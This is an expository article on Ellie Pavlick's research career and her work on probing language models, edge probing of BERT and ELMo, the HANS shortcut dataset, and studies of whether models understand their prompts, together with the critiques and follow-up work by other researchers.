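# Ellie Pavlick's influence on probing, interpretability and the debate about meaning in language models

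## Background: Pavlick, her collaborators and the ways of testing a language model

Ellie Pavlick is a computer scientist at Brown University who studies what goes on inside language models, the programs that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots. She asks whether these models represent language in ways that a linguist or a cognitive scientist would recognise, with parts of speech, grammatical roles and concepts that combine, or whether they reach the same answers by other means. The question bears on an older argument about whether a system trained only on text can mean anything by the words it produces. Pavlick has worked on it since 2018 with colleagues at Google and students at Brown, who are first authors on many of the papers.

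### Career

Pavlick earned bachelor's degrees in economics from Johns Hopkins University and in saxophone performance from the Peabody Conservatory in 2012, and a doctorate in computer and information science from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017, according to the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign's profile *Ellie Pavlick*. At Pennsylvania she worked under Chris Callison-Burch and helped build a database that pairs 100 million English phrases with expressions of equivalent meaning. Such equivalents rarely mean exactly the same thing. In an interview with The Brown Daily Herald during her first autumn at Brown, Pavlick gave the example of the difference between "I'm going to Michigan" and "I'm going home".

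Paraphrase led her to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. She told Potts and Alic (2022), in a Stanford *Podcast episode*, that she would check paid annotators' answers to reject the bad ones and find that she could see their point. One example is whether "a picture of a barbecue" implies "a picture of a machine". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that disagreements over such pairs often persist when researchers collect more ratings or vary the context, so they are not just careless mistakes. This matters because a test of whether a model understands a sentence usually assumes that people agree on the answer.

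After a year at Google Research in New York, Pavlick joined Brown in July 2018 and founded the Language Understanding and Representation Lab (LUNAR). Brown's faculty page now lists her as Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor of Computer Science, Associate Professor of Linguistics and an associate chair of computer science. She also directs the NSF AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants, which has a $20 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to guide the development of AI assistants for mental and behavioural health.

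Pavlick kept her ties to Google after the move. Her own page, *Ellie Pavlick*, lists her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, though it still gives her earlier rank of assistant professor. In the Stanford interview, she said one reason she worked there was that she could run experiments on PaLM, then Google's newest large model, which she could not have done from Brown alone. It bothered her that research depended on this kind of access. In a *Community Spotlight* from Brown's Carney Institute for Brain Science, she said her academic interests had expanded from computer science to linguistics, then to cognitive science and lately to neuroscience.

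### Collaborators

Ian Tenney, a colleague of Pavlick's at Google, led the work on edge probing, a way of reading grammatical information out of a model's internal states. Pavlick called him the driving force behind it. Tenney later worked on software for exploring how a language model behaves on individual examples, introduced in *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (Wexler and Tenney, 2020). Two other early collaborators, R. Thomas McCoy and Tal Linzen, worked with Pavlick on HANS, a 2019 test set that exposes shortcuts models take in natural language inference.

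Albert Webson, Roma Patel and Aaron Traylor were in the lab by autumn 2018. Webson led the experiments on whether models follow the instructions in their prompts, and Patel led a study of whether text-trained models can map words onto spaces such as colour and direction. According to her *About* page, Patel also attended the 2018 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins where edge probing began. She was at Google DeepMind by July 2025. Traylor led work on whether models can learn the difference between "and" and "or" from text alone. Charles Lovering, another doctoral student, worked on what it would take to show that a neural network has a concept. He finished his doctorate in 2023 and joined Kensho Technologies as a research scientist.

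Jack Merullo and Michael Lepori worked with Pavlick later, after the lab had turned from reading a model's internal states to altering them. Merullo, whose *About Me* page names Pavlick and Carsten Eickhoff as his doctoral advisers, traced how components of a model produce an answer. By October 2025 he was at Goodfire, an interpretability company, which is his affiliation on Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues' *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Lepori was a second-year graduate student in January 2024, working with Pavlick and the vision scientist Thomas Serre. In February 2026 he still gave Brown as his affiliation on a paper he had written while at Google DeepMind.

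### Layers and representations

A language model first splits a text into words or pieces of words and looks up a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, for each piece. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. Each layer uses the vectors for the whole text to compute a new vector for every position, mixing in information from other positions. BERT, the 2018 Google model studied in much of the early work, has twelve layers and 768 numbers per vector in its smaller version. The vector for a word at a given layer is that word's representation.

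A language model looks up the same vector for "dog" in "the dog slept" and in "doubts dog the project". After a few layers, the vectors for the two uses differ because the sentences around them differ. Researchers call such vectors contextual representations.

None of the 768 numbers is labelled "noun". Lepori made a similar point about images in another *Community Spotlight* from the Carney Institute (2024). To a person, a blue circle has a colour and a shape, and the two can vary separately. A network receives a grid of pixel values and may learn to answer "blue circle" without ever computing the colour and the shape separately. Its answers on blue circles would be the same either way. The difference might show only in its answers on a red circle or a blue square, or in its internal vectors.

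### Three kinds of evidence

In the Stanford interview, Pavlick used the question of whether a language model knows that "cat" is a noun to explain why she had come to want several kinds of evidence for one claim.

A behavioural diagnostic tests a model using only its inputs and outputs. For example, a system that marks the nouns in a sentence and scores well on ordinary text may have learned what a noun is, or it may mark whatever word follows "the". The sentence "the very old cat slept" distinguishes the two, since the shortcut picks out "very" and the proper rule picks out "cat". A good diagnostic consists of many such cases, each chosen to detect a particular shortcut. It can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody thought of, so a model that passes may still be using another one.

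A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. To test for information about nouns, for example, a researcher keeps the model fixed and collects the vectors of several thousand words from sentences in which people have marked the nouns. The probe then learns to tell nouns from other words using only the vectors. In the simplest version, it computes a score *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the word's vector, *w* is a list of learned weights and *b* is a learned constant, and it classifies the word as a noun when *s* is above zero. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain information about nouns in a form that a simple formula can extract.

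However, a probe could achieve high accuracy just by memorising which words tend to be nouns, since a word like "cat" nearly always is one. Researchers therefore train the same probe on vectors that ignore context and use its score as a lexical baseline. Only the improvement over that baseline can count as evidence that the model has derived information from the sentence.

Even a large improvement does not show that the model uses the information. Pavlick worried that a model might encode that a word is a noun but base its prediction on something else, such as a capital letter. A causal intervention tests for this by changing the internal state and running the rest of the model to see whether the output changes. With the probe above, one could subtract from each vector the part that lies along *w*, replacing *h* with *h* − ((*w* · *h*) / (*w* · *w*)) *w*. The probe's score then equals *b*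 for every word, so the probe can no longer tell a noun from a verb. If the model still treats "cat" as a noun, it was not relying on that direction alone. It may hold the same information elsewhere in the vector, so an unchanged output does not show that the information is unused. If the output does change, the reason may be that the subtraction also damaged something unrelated.

Pavlick also required that the same probe work for "cat" in one sentence and "dog" in another, because a system that handled each word through a separate mechanism would have a collection of facts about words but no general notion of a noun. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) drew on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts to turn requirements like this into tests for image models.

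*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, including Patel and Pavlick, 2025) uses the different kinds of evidence to test whether models distinguish events by how possible they are. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with yesterday inconceivable. One behavioural measure compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. Some of the test pairs use the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so that vocabulary alone cannot distinguish them.

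For the internal measure, the researchers took the vector at each sentence's final full stop, subtracted one member of a pair from the other and averaged the differences over many pairs. The average is a direction in the model's internal space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's vector lay further along that direction. In models with at least two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), this method matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction in the test sets. It did worse in smaller models, where sentence probability was better at telling probable from inconceivable events. The researchers also steered models' output by adding the directions to their internal states, and described this causal evidence as preliminary.

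A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), a paper Pavlick did not co-write, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a given context if researchers can decode it but it has no causal effect on the response. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid, moved at random between neighbouring squares, and gave four openly available models the resulting long sequences of words without showing them the grid. With enough text, words from neighbouring squares had similar vectors, and the distances between the vectors reflected the grid's layout.

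The researchers then showed the models examples of a simple rule, such as "go from each word to the one two squares below it", and asked for a new case. All the models struggled. Accuracy reached about 40 per cent on a four-by-four grid, while guessing any neighbour would have scored about 30 per cent on one-step rules. When the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, some models passed 75 per cent on the same rules. Neither difficulty with the rule nor a missing grid can therefore fully explain the failure. Measuring only the vectors would have greatly overstated what these models could do.

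### What came before

These methods predate Pavlick's work. In 2016 Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg tested whether an earlier type of neural network could make verbs agree with their subjects in sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the noun just before the verb differs in number from the subject. The network made more errors when more such nouns came between subject and verb. This was already a full behavioural diagnostic, because a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get these sentences wrong.

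Probing also has a clear history. In 2016, Xing Shi, Inkit Padhi and Kevin Knight trained classifiers to recover grammatical information from the internal vectors of translation systems. Yonatan Belinkov and colleagues did the same for parts of speech and word forms in 2017, and found that lower layers were better for word structure. Also in 2017, Yossi Adi and colleagues tested whether a single vector for a whole sentence preserved its length, words and word order. Alexis Conneau and colleagues extended that approach to ten properties in 2018.

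Pavlick said that she and Tenney had the Conneau paper in mind at the 2018 Johns Hopkins workshop. The organisers had planned to build better sentence vectors, along the lines of a method called skip-thought, but the group changed course after the arrival of ELMo, a language model whose word vectors depended on context. Tenney and Pavlick took on the evaluation. Their method, edge probing, kept the frozen model and small classifier of the earlier studies but examined words and phrases inside a sentence. Tenney proposed applying it systematically across the many existing kinds of linguistic annotation. They contributed breadth and a common format more than the basic idea.

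Pavlick also taught these methods in *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020), a tutorial at the field's main conference. It presented probing classifiers and behavioural test suites among the main lines of work, together with their limitations. The three presenters judged that the area still lacked a common framework. Wei, Garrette and colleagues, including Linzen and Pavlick, built directly on the agreement tests in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021). They trained several copies of BERT from scratch so that they could control how often each verb appeared. The models often chose the right verb form for subject–verb pairs they had never seen, which suggests they had learned something like a rule, but the frequency of the verb forms still affected their predictions.

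### Hypotheses over rankings

Pavlick told Potts and Alic that she was proud never to have submitted a paper with a record score on a benchmark, one of the shared tests by which the field ranks its models. She thought benchmarks had driven much of the field's progress, and they still seemed to her adequate for someone who wants a good question-answering system. But she considered them less suited to testing understanding, because what counts as understanding depends on a theory. Her lab therefore tries to establish whether a model is consistent with a particular theory by stated criteria, and leaves it to others to argue over which theory to care about.

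Her work on disagreement gave her another reason not to rely on scores alone. If people agree with one another on only 30 per cent of the items in a test, a model that scores 30 per cent might seem to have reached human level even if it is guessing, whereas the people could each explain their answers.

This outlook also changes the purpose of a dataset. HANS was built to test one hypothesis, that models judge a sentence to follow from another when the two share most of their words. Once other researchers began training models on similar examples, a good score on HANS became weaker evidence that a model had stopped relying on shared words. Pavlick argued that test data should be replaced sooner and that more people should collect their own. This makes results from different laboratories harder to compare, and allowing such comparisons is much of the value of benchmarks. She did not want everybody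 to work her way, however, since the models she studies came largely from people trying things to see what worked.

Not all of her own research fit the description either. She said that the study in which she and Tenney compared BERT's layers was exploratory, and that she had since wondered whether its neat result was real or a coincidence.

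## Edge probing and its critics, 2018 to 2026

Tenney and Pavlick tried edge probing on ELMo first. BERT came out as the 2018 Johns Hopkins workshop was ending, and Pavlick told Potts and Alic that the team reran everything because a paper without BERT would no longer seem relevant. The published paper, *What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), compared ELMo, BERT, OpenAI's first GPT and CoVe, which was trained on translation. It has eleven authors from five institutions, with Tenney first and Pavlick last.

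### How the method works

To test for who did the pushing in "Mary pushed John", the researchers run the sentence through the frozen model and give the probe the vectors from two spans, "pushed" and "Mary". A span may contain several words, so the probe combines its vectors into a weighted average, using learned weights. It then joins the two averages end to end and passes them through a small two-layer neural network, which gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1.

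The probe receives the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" but not the vector for "John". If it labels Mary as the pusher in "Mary pushed John" and as the person pushed in "John pushed Mary", the difference must come from those two vectors. The lexical baseline gets the same vectors for both sentences, so it must give Mary the same label in both.

The name "edge probing" comes from treating each label as an edge in a graph over the sentence. This format let the group reuse existing annotations for eight kinds of task, two of which had two datasets each. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

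| Task | Example of a correct label | ELMo, lexical baseline | ELMo, gain from context | BERT-large, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" is a noun | 90.4 | 6.3 | 96.9 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase | 69.1 | 15.4 | 87.0 |
| Dependencies | "atmosphere" is the subject in "atmosphere is always fun" | 80.4 | 13.6 | 95.4 |
| Entities | "Disney" is an organisation | 92.0 | 3.5 | 96.5 |
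| Semantic roles | Mary is the pusher in "Mary pushed John" | 74.1 | 16.0 | 92.3 |
| Coreference, ordinary text | "Disney" and a later "it" are the same thing | 75.3 | 8.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference, hard pronouns | "they" are the characters in "characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy" | 54.3 | −0.8 | 61.4 |
| Semantic proto-roles, first set | Mary is aware of pushing John | 80.1 | 4.7 | 85.8 |
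| Semantic proto-roles, second set | the same kind of property, in web text | 82.1 | 1.0 | 84.1 |
| Relations | a burst and the pressure behind it are effect and cause | 55.7 | 22.1 | 82.4 |

The researchers supply the spans, so these scores measure only how well a model labels them. Finding the spans as well would be harder.

### What context adds

ELMo averaged 84.4 with context, compared with 75.4 for the lexical baseline, and BERT-large averaged 87.3. The gains were mostly larger for grammar than for meaning. Even within semantic roles, ELMo gained 19.0 points on core roles such as the doer of an action, which grammar largely determines, but only 8.8 on others such as purpose or cause. Its 1.0-point gain on the second proto-role set was no larger than the margin of error.

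Many relations depend on a single revealing word, such as "caused" for cause and effect, so they are less of an exception than they look. When Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline an unordered list of the words in the sentence, it recovered more than 70 per cent of ELMo's advantage.

The group ran two further controls to test where ELMo's gains came from. In the first, they replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones. This network still beat the lexical baseline, because even random weights mix in some information about neighbouring words, but ELMo's training accounted for over 70 per cent of the full improvement. In the second, they let the baseline see nearby words. Adding one word on each side closed 72 per cent of the gap between the baseline and ELMo, and adding two closed 79 per cent. For constituents, the baseline matched ELMo with two words on each side.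 More of the gap remained on coreference and proto-roles, which suggests that ELMo's smaller gains there came mainly from distant words.

"What do you learn from context?" concluded that contextual vectors encode syntax more than higher-level meaning. This fits ELMo better than BERT, because BERT-large improved on its lexical baseline about as much on ordinary coreference (15.7 points) as on syntactic dependencies (15.2).

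### The order of the layers

In the same experiments, probes that could combine all the layers of BERT or GPT scored one to three points higher on average than probes given only the top layer and the word vectors, so the useful information was apparently in the middle layers. Tenney suggested probing layer by layer, and Pavlick recalled that when they put the graphs for the different tasks in order, the result looked exactly as they would have expected.

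Older language-processing systems used what is called the classical pipeline, a series of separate programs that first tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) expected information to appear in BERT's layers in the same order, and used two measures to test this.

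The first depends on how the probe combines the layers. For each task it learns a set of positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix the 24 layers of BERT-large with the word vectors at layer 0:

*h* = γ(*s*₀*h*₀ + *s*₁*h*₁ + … + *s*₂₄*h*₂₄)

Here *h*₀ to *h*₂₄ are a word's vectors at each layer, *s*₀ to *s*₂₄ are the weights and γ is a learned scale. The centre of gravity is the weighted average of the layer numbers, 0·*s*₀ + 1·*s*₁ + … + 24·*s*₂₄. In a model with three layers and weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on layers 0 to 3, it is 2.0.

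For the second measure, the researchers trained a series of probes. One saw only layer 0, the next saw layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. Let Δ₁ be the number of points gained by adding layer 1, Δ₂ the number gained by adding layer 2, and so on. The expected layer is then

(1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + 24·Δ₂₄) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₄)

If the score rises by 10 points at layer 1, 5 at layer 2 and 5 at layer 3, the expected layer is (10 + 10 + 15) / 20 = 1.75. Examples that the probe already gets right from layer 0 do not count.

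On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The smaller BERT showed the same general order. Relations and proto-roles had no clear location, since their weights were spread almost evenly over the network. The two measures put the same tasks at quite different depths. Most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, whereas the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The paper explained this difference by suggesting that shallow cues are enough to resolve many easy examples early, while hard ones need the later layers.

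Individual sentences did not always follow the average order. One example begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat". Probes on the lower layers of the smaller BERT labelled "toronto" as a place. In higher layers, after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing being smoked, the label changed to organisation, meaning the sports team. The paper presents this as a sign that higher-level information can revise a lower-level decision. However, the labels come from separately trained probes, and the experiment did not test whether the role information caused the change.

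Pavlick raised this problem herself in the Stanford interview. She said the paper makes no explicit causal claim, but one would really like to show that semantic roles depend on parts of speech. All the curves peak somewhere in the middle, and there are several ways to define the layer at which something happens. She had since seen a warning in Charles Lovering's work on a system that plays the board game Hex. As the system got better at the game, every probe for concepts the game requires improved too, but the lab could find no evidence that learning a concept had made the system play better.

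### What the probe learns by itself

A probe is trained on the task it is used to test, so a high score might reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model represents. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label. For example, "cat" might get label 17 wherever it appears, and "ran" label 3. These labels carry no linguistic information, so a probe can predict them only by memorising them. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

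On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on the random labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer, like the one in edge probing, scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It was barely more accurate on the real task but could memorise far more. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and left part-of-speech accuracy at 97.2 per cent.

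Edge probing already partly controlled for this. Its lexical baseline uses the same classifier, so memorising labels word by word should raise the scores of both the baseline and the full model, and largely cancel out when they are compared. But the probe itself could also compute a label from traces of neighbouring words in the vector, and the scrambled version of ELMo shows that such traces help even when the network has learned nothing.

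The results also complicate comparisons between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang thought the first layer might simply make each word easier to identify.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the distinction between a probe learning a task and finding the information for it. They defined the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, *I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*), where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about a label *T*, measured in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the vector *R*. A more accurate probe gives a better estimate, so they argued that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. They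 also saw no reason for selectivity to penalise memorising, since people learn words that way too.

A more awkward consequence of their argument is that a perfect probe would reveal something about English but nothing about BERT. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one could in principle work back from the vectors to the sentence, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does.

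They also tested a multilingual BERT in eleven languages against fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. For part of speech, BERT's vectors were more informative in only five languages. For dependency labels, they were more informative in all eleven. The largest gain as a share of total uncertainty was in English, where the total was 4.48 bits. FastText left 1.00 bit unexplained and BERT left 0.45. That gain is only 12 per cent of the total, but it is more than half of what fastText left unexplained.

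In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied that mutual information is the wrong quantity. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the readable version, but someone without the key can use only the readable one. They proposed measuring usable information, which is the information a specified family of probes can extract. The choice of family then becomes a hypothesis about how the model stores the property. This seems the better account of what edge probing measures, and Pimentel and colleagues had themselves urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. On this account, a statement such as "BERT encodes semantic roles" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of probe can extract them.

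Hewitt and colleagues also changed how probes are compared with a baseline. If a layer kept only the part-of-speech information that could not be guessed from the word itself, it would do worse than the word vectors and look uninformative. They therefore gave one probe both the word vector and the layer's vector, gave another the word vector alone, and took the difference in performance. Measured this way, part-of-speech information lasted much deeper into ELMo and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, than earlier tests had suggested. The information that faded in RoBERTa was already available from the word. The cumulative probes in the BERT study had partly avoided this problem because they always included layer 0.

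### Doubts about the order

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, confirmed the results of the BERT study but disputed that they show a pipeline. The relevant words are further apart in some tasks than in others, and long examples tend to need higher layers. In an invented case, dependencies might have an expected layer of 2 for short examples and 5 for long ones, and entities 3 and 6. Dependencies come earlier at either length. But if the dataset contains only long dependencies and short entities, dependencies average 5 and entities 3, so the order reverses.

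They found this pattern for dependencies and entities in the smaller BERT. They could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths in each task. Most of the 5,040 possible rankings could not be produced this way, so the nature of the task evidently matters too. But a ranking that changes with the choice of sentences is poor evidence for a fixed sequence of processing. They recommended comparing tasks at matched lengths.

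De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and in multilingual BERT, so it is not peculiar to English. They also found differences within a single task that an average position for "part of speech" hides. They trained a part-of-speech probe on every layer of both models and examined the 1,720 words that at least one probe got wrong. Among these words, the probes recognised nouns in early layers and verbs in later ones, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers.

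*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* left open how BERT might assemble a single parse. *Derivational Probing* (2025) combines the earlier paper's expected-layer measure with the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019. A structural probe learns to transform a model's vectors so that the distance between two words matches the number of steps between them in the sentence's parse tree. In BERT, the internal structure of subject and object phrases emerged in lower layers than the links between the main verb and its direct dependents. This supports the idea that BERT builds a parse from small units to large ones. But links to the main verb often cross more words, so length may explain some of the difference.

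All these probes test for categories that linguists had already marked in the data. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, pointed out that this adds some outside knowledge to the probe. They contrasted probing with a method that trains no classifier and measures how strongly each word affects BERT's predictions of the others. That method also revealed syntactic structure in BERT, but the structure did not closely resemble the linguists' annotation. Pavlick thought the success of probes vindicated the linguists, since models that had never been given their categories turned out to contain them. But a probe trained on those categories could not have discovered different ones, so it cannot show that BERT relies on them.

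### Later use

The group released its code in jiant, a software toolkit that came out of the workshop. Slobodkin and colleagues used jiant's default settings in their critique of edge probing.

The eight tasks were still in use in 2025, when Zhou, Jiang and colleagues used them in *Do We Really Need GNNs with Explicit Structural Modeling?* to test whether adding a parse tree improves a model's vectors. They inserted an extra trainable component between the frozen model and the probe. A component that transformed each word's vector separately consistently improved the scores, while one that only passed information along the tree often lowered them. They concluded that explicit structure is unnecessary. But the extra component learns from the same labels as the probe, so it also makes the probe more powerful. Hewitt and Liang's question about whether the model or the probe has learned the task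 therefore applies here too.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested structural probes on BERT-large and two models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama 2. The probes tended to link words that were merely close together. Putting three words between subject and verb cut accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points, and the probes also did worse on deeply nested sentences. Word predictability made little difference. In the 2019 edge-probing study, ELMo's dependency score fell by only seven points over eight words, but that probe was given the two words to label and did not have to find the link. These findings may not carry over to the models of 2026, which are far more capable.

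Edge probing is only one kind of probing. Hewitt and Liang trace linear probes to several papers from 2016, including one by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio on reading the intermediate layers of neural networks. A linear classifier that monitors a running model for some property, reading one vector at a time, belongs to that older line of work. It doesn't need the spans or linguistic tasks that Tenney and Pavlick's group added.

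### Information that goes unused

Tenney and colleagues had warned in the BERT study that a probe can find a pattern without showing how the model uses it, and can miss a pattern that is present. They recommended combining probes with behavioural tests.

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020), which Pavlick and Tenney co-wrote, applied edge probes to BERT before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to one task. Fine-tuning on natural language inference lowered the dependency score by only 0.5 points from 95.5, and on question answering by 2.5. The lexical baseline was 15.6 points below the original score. Yet behavioural tests such as HANS had shown that models fine-tuned for inference often ignore syntax and rely on words shared between the two sentences. The models still encoded grammatical information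 but apparently answered without using it.

*Derivational Probing* looks for a connection between the layers and behaviour by comparing sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" with versions that have the wrong verb form, "avoids". BERT's preference for the correct version was related to the layer at which the links to the main verb emerged, even when the final parse was right. The smaller BERT chose correctly in 984 of 1,000 cases, which leaves only 16 failures to compare. The relation is also only a correlation, because nobody moved those links to another layer to see whether BERT's choice of verb would change.

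## From passing a test to finding the cause, 2019 to 2026

### Shortcuts in natural language inference

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS dataset because a model can score well at natural language inference without interpreting either sentence. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model might accept this inference because it can interpret the passive, or because every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. Changing the first sentence to "The actor was paid by the judge" separates the two explanations, because the words still match but the first sentence no longer entails the second.

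Training on MNLI, a standard set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, rewards the shortcut, which gives the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong answer for only 261. In about half of those 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about "not".

HANS covers this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, with 10,000 sentence pairs for each. The table gives BERT's percentage accuracy after fine-tuning on MNLI. Guessing would score 50%.

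| Shortcut: a sentence implies... | Pair where the shortcut fails | BERT where it works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything built from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| any complete phrase or clause inside it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

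BERT scored 84 per cent on MNLI's own test questions. The three other models in the study never scored above 11 per cent on questions where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Paid annotators also found HANS hard and answered 76 per cent of it correctly. But they did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, so the difficulty of the sentences does not explain BERT's uneven scores.

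McCoy and colleagues mostly blamed the training data. BERT failed on every pair that only swapped subject and object, although other tests had shown that it could tell the two apart. When they added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to its training, it scored 100 per cent throughout. In another run they left out the passives whose second sentence follows from the first, and BERT then rejected all those passives. It had apparently learned another shortcut from the remaining examples, which was to answer "no" to any passive.

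Pavlick told Potts and Alic that this remedy made her squeamish. A model might develop a separate way of handling artificial sentences, which would raise its score on HANS without changing how it handles natural ones.

Her own lab has kept using HANS, but for the narrower purpose of checking whether a given model has changed, which is easier than showing that a model understands inference. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, suspected that training a model on text written by a similar model would reinforce its existing shortcuts. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on synthetic inference examples and tested it on HANS. The extra training did not increase the model's use of shortcuts, but it did not reliably reduce it either.

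### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

By 2021 researchers often described tasks to models in prompts, and many assumed that this helped for the same reason instructions help people. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested this assumption with more than 30 prompts for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described the task properly, for example by asking "Are we justified in saying that" the second sentence is true. Others described a different task, such as judging whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant prompts put an unrelated remark between the two sentences, such as a warning about boiling bonito flakes for too long. A last group had no added text.

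The models learned from 4 to 256 examples, and their accuracy after each number of examples measured how fast they learned. They learned as fast with irrelevant prompts as with proper ones. This held for every model, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which saw 16 examples in its prompt. Results with misleading prompts varied. T0, a model trained to follow instructions, did better when the wrong task was similar to inference, such as paraphrase, while the smaller ALBERT did better when the wrong task was less similar. The models did clearly worse when prompts had no added text, so they were not simply ignoring the wording.

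The choice of answer words affected performance more than the instructions did. After training on 32 examples, ALBERT scored 22 points higher when "yes" meant that the second sentence followed from the first than when "no" meant this. A misleading prompt with "yes" and "no" as answers often beat a proper prompt with "cat" and "dog" as answers.

T0++, which was trained on more tasks than the other versions of T0, was a partial exception. It distinguished all the types of prompt when it had no examples to learn from. But it scored 78 per cent on inference when the prompt asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored about 53 per cent.

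Webson and Pavlick took this as evidence against human-like understanding of instructions. Their argument relied on a claim about people that they had not tested. They found it hard to imagine a person scoring 72 per cent, as T0++ did, when the only "instruction" was a remark about being glad that Middle English had lost most of its inflections.

Two years later the group tested people in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023). Each participant answered a single question, so that nobody could work out the task from earlier ones. With the Middle English remark as the instruction, people scored 79 per cent on inference, and four models scored between 67 and 83. The questions were easier than those in the first study, so the 79 is not directly comparable with the 72 in that study. But people evidently do fall back on inference when the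 instruction is useless, so the earlier objection to models for doing the same fails.

The objection about misleading prompts held up when the researchers compared models with people. They chose pairs of texts for which the stated task and inference have opposite answers. In one pair, the first text says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the second calls a female rabbit a buck. Asked whether the two share many similar words, someone following the instruction answers yes, while someone doing inference answers no. People generally did the task they were given. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to do inference anyway, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 was closer to people, though its results varied widely between prompts. On one prompt about paraphrase, GPT-4 did inference every time and people never did.

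These models are more than three years old, and GPT-4's results suggest that this failure was already diminishing. Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025) found a related weakness in stronger models in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*. They gave models hard optimisation problems in textbook form, as everyday situations such as planning a party, and with a rule inverted. The models were most accurate on the textbook versions. Reasoning models did better overall, but their accuracy still varied a good deal with the presentation. Falling back on a familiar task when the instructions describe another could explain the errors on the inverted problems, but not those on the everyday ones.

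*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) also supports the lesson about testing people. It revisited an experiment in which people had easily beaten models at reading comprehension, and found that they did so only when they could reread the text while answering. When they couldn't, they scored below GPT-4, and OpenAI's o1 made no errors.

### Removing information from BERT

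The prompt studies examined only inputs and outputs. Working independently of Pavlick's lab, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) connected probing to behaviour in *Amnesic Probing*. They deleted the information a probe finds and measured how much worse the model then performed.

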